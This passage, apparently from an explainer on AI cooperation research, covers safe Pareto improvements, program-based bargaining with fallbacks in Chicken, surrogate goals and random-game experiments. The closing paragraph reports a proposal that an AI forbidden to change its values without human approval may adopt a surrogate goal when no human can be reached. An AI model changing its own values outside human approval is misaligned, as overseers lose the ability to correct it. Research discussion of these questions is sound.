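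DiGiovanni and colleagues generalise this. Each program offers a set of outcomes that it would accept, rather than a single proposal, and that set may depend on the other program's set. Under similar assumptions about punishment, a player never loses by including fallbacks that give the other player no more than its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome or, if higher, what the other player would have got anyway. If both players include such fallbacks, each gets at least its own lowest payoff in any efficient outcome.

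In Chicken, that guaranteed payoff is 1. If the drivers bargain as they did in the many-round race at L = 8, a clash gives each of them 1 instead of −8, and their expected payoff rises from 1 to 2.29. But if they take the fallback into account, standing firm is never worse than yielding and is better whenever the other driver yields, so both stand firm and get 1. This is the same as their average payoff in the race, but without the risk of −8.

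### Demands that grow because conflict is safer

The main practical obstacle is the fear that safer conflict will encourage bigger demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to join only if the other side's participation doesn't increase that side's demands, and it considers two possible tests. The first is whether an agent would make the same demands if its counterpart refused to join. The second is whether it would make the same demands regardless of its prior beliefs about the counterpart joining.

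Reading an agent's code could show whether it passes the first test, at least if the program is simple. The second test is harder to check, because the code may not show what the developers expected when they chose the demand. An agent that demands 80% might have done so in any case, or its developers might have chosen 80% because they knew a clash would be harmless. The Center hasn't settled whether passing the second test is necessary.

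DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the players submit their programs simultaneously, can read each other's code and know each other's payoffs. They leave open what happens when one side moves first, since its choice might then reveal private information. The Center thinks that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that rushes to commit might therefore lose the chance to make its conflicts less destructive.

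Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced larger safe improvements than earlier methods did, and produced them much more often. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, since each side could ask for more of the gain.

The Center considers it likely, but not certain, that any AI advanced enough to fight a catastrophic war would also find these methods. It reports informally that current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background. Developers could also rule the methods out by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, to keep it from going astray. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never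 adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests a narrow exception that lets the AI adopt one when it cannot reach any human.
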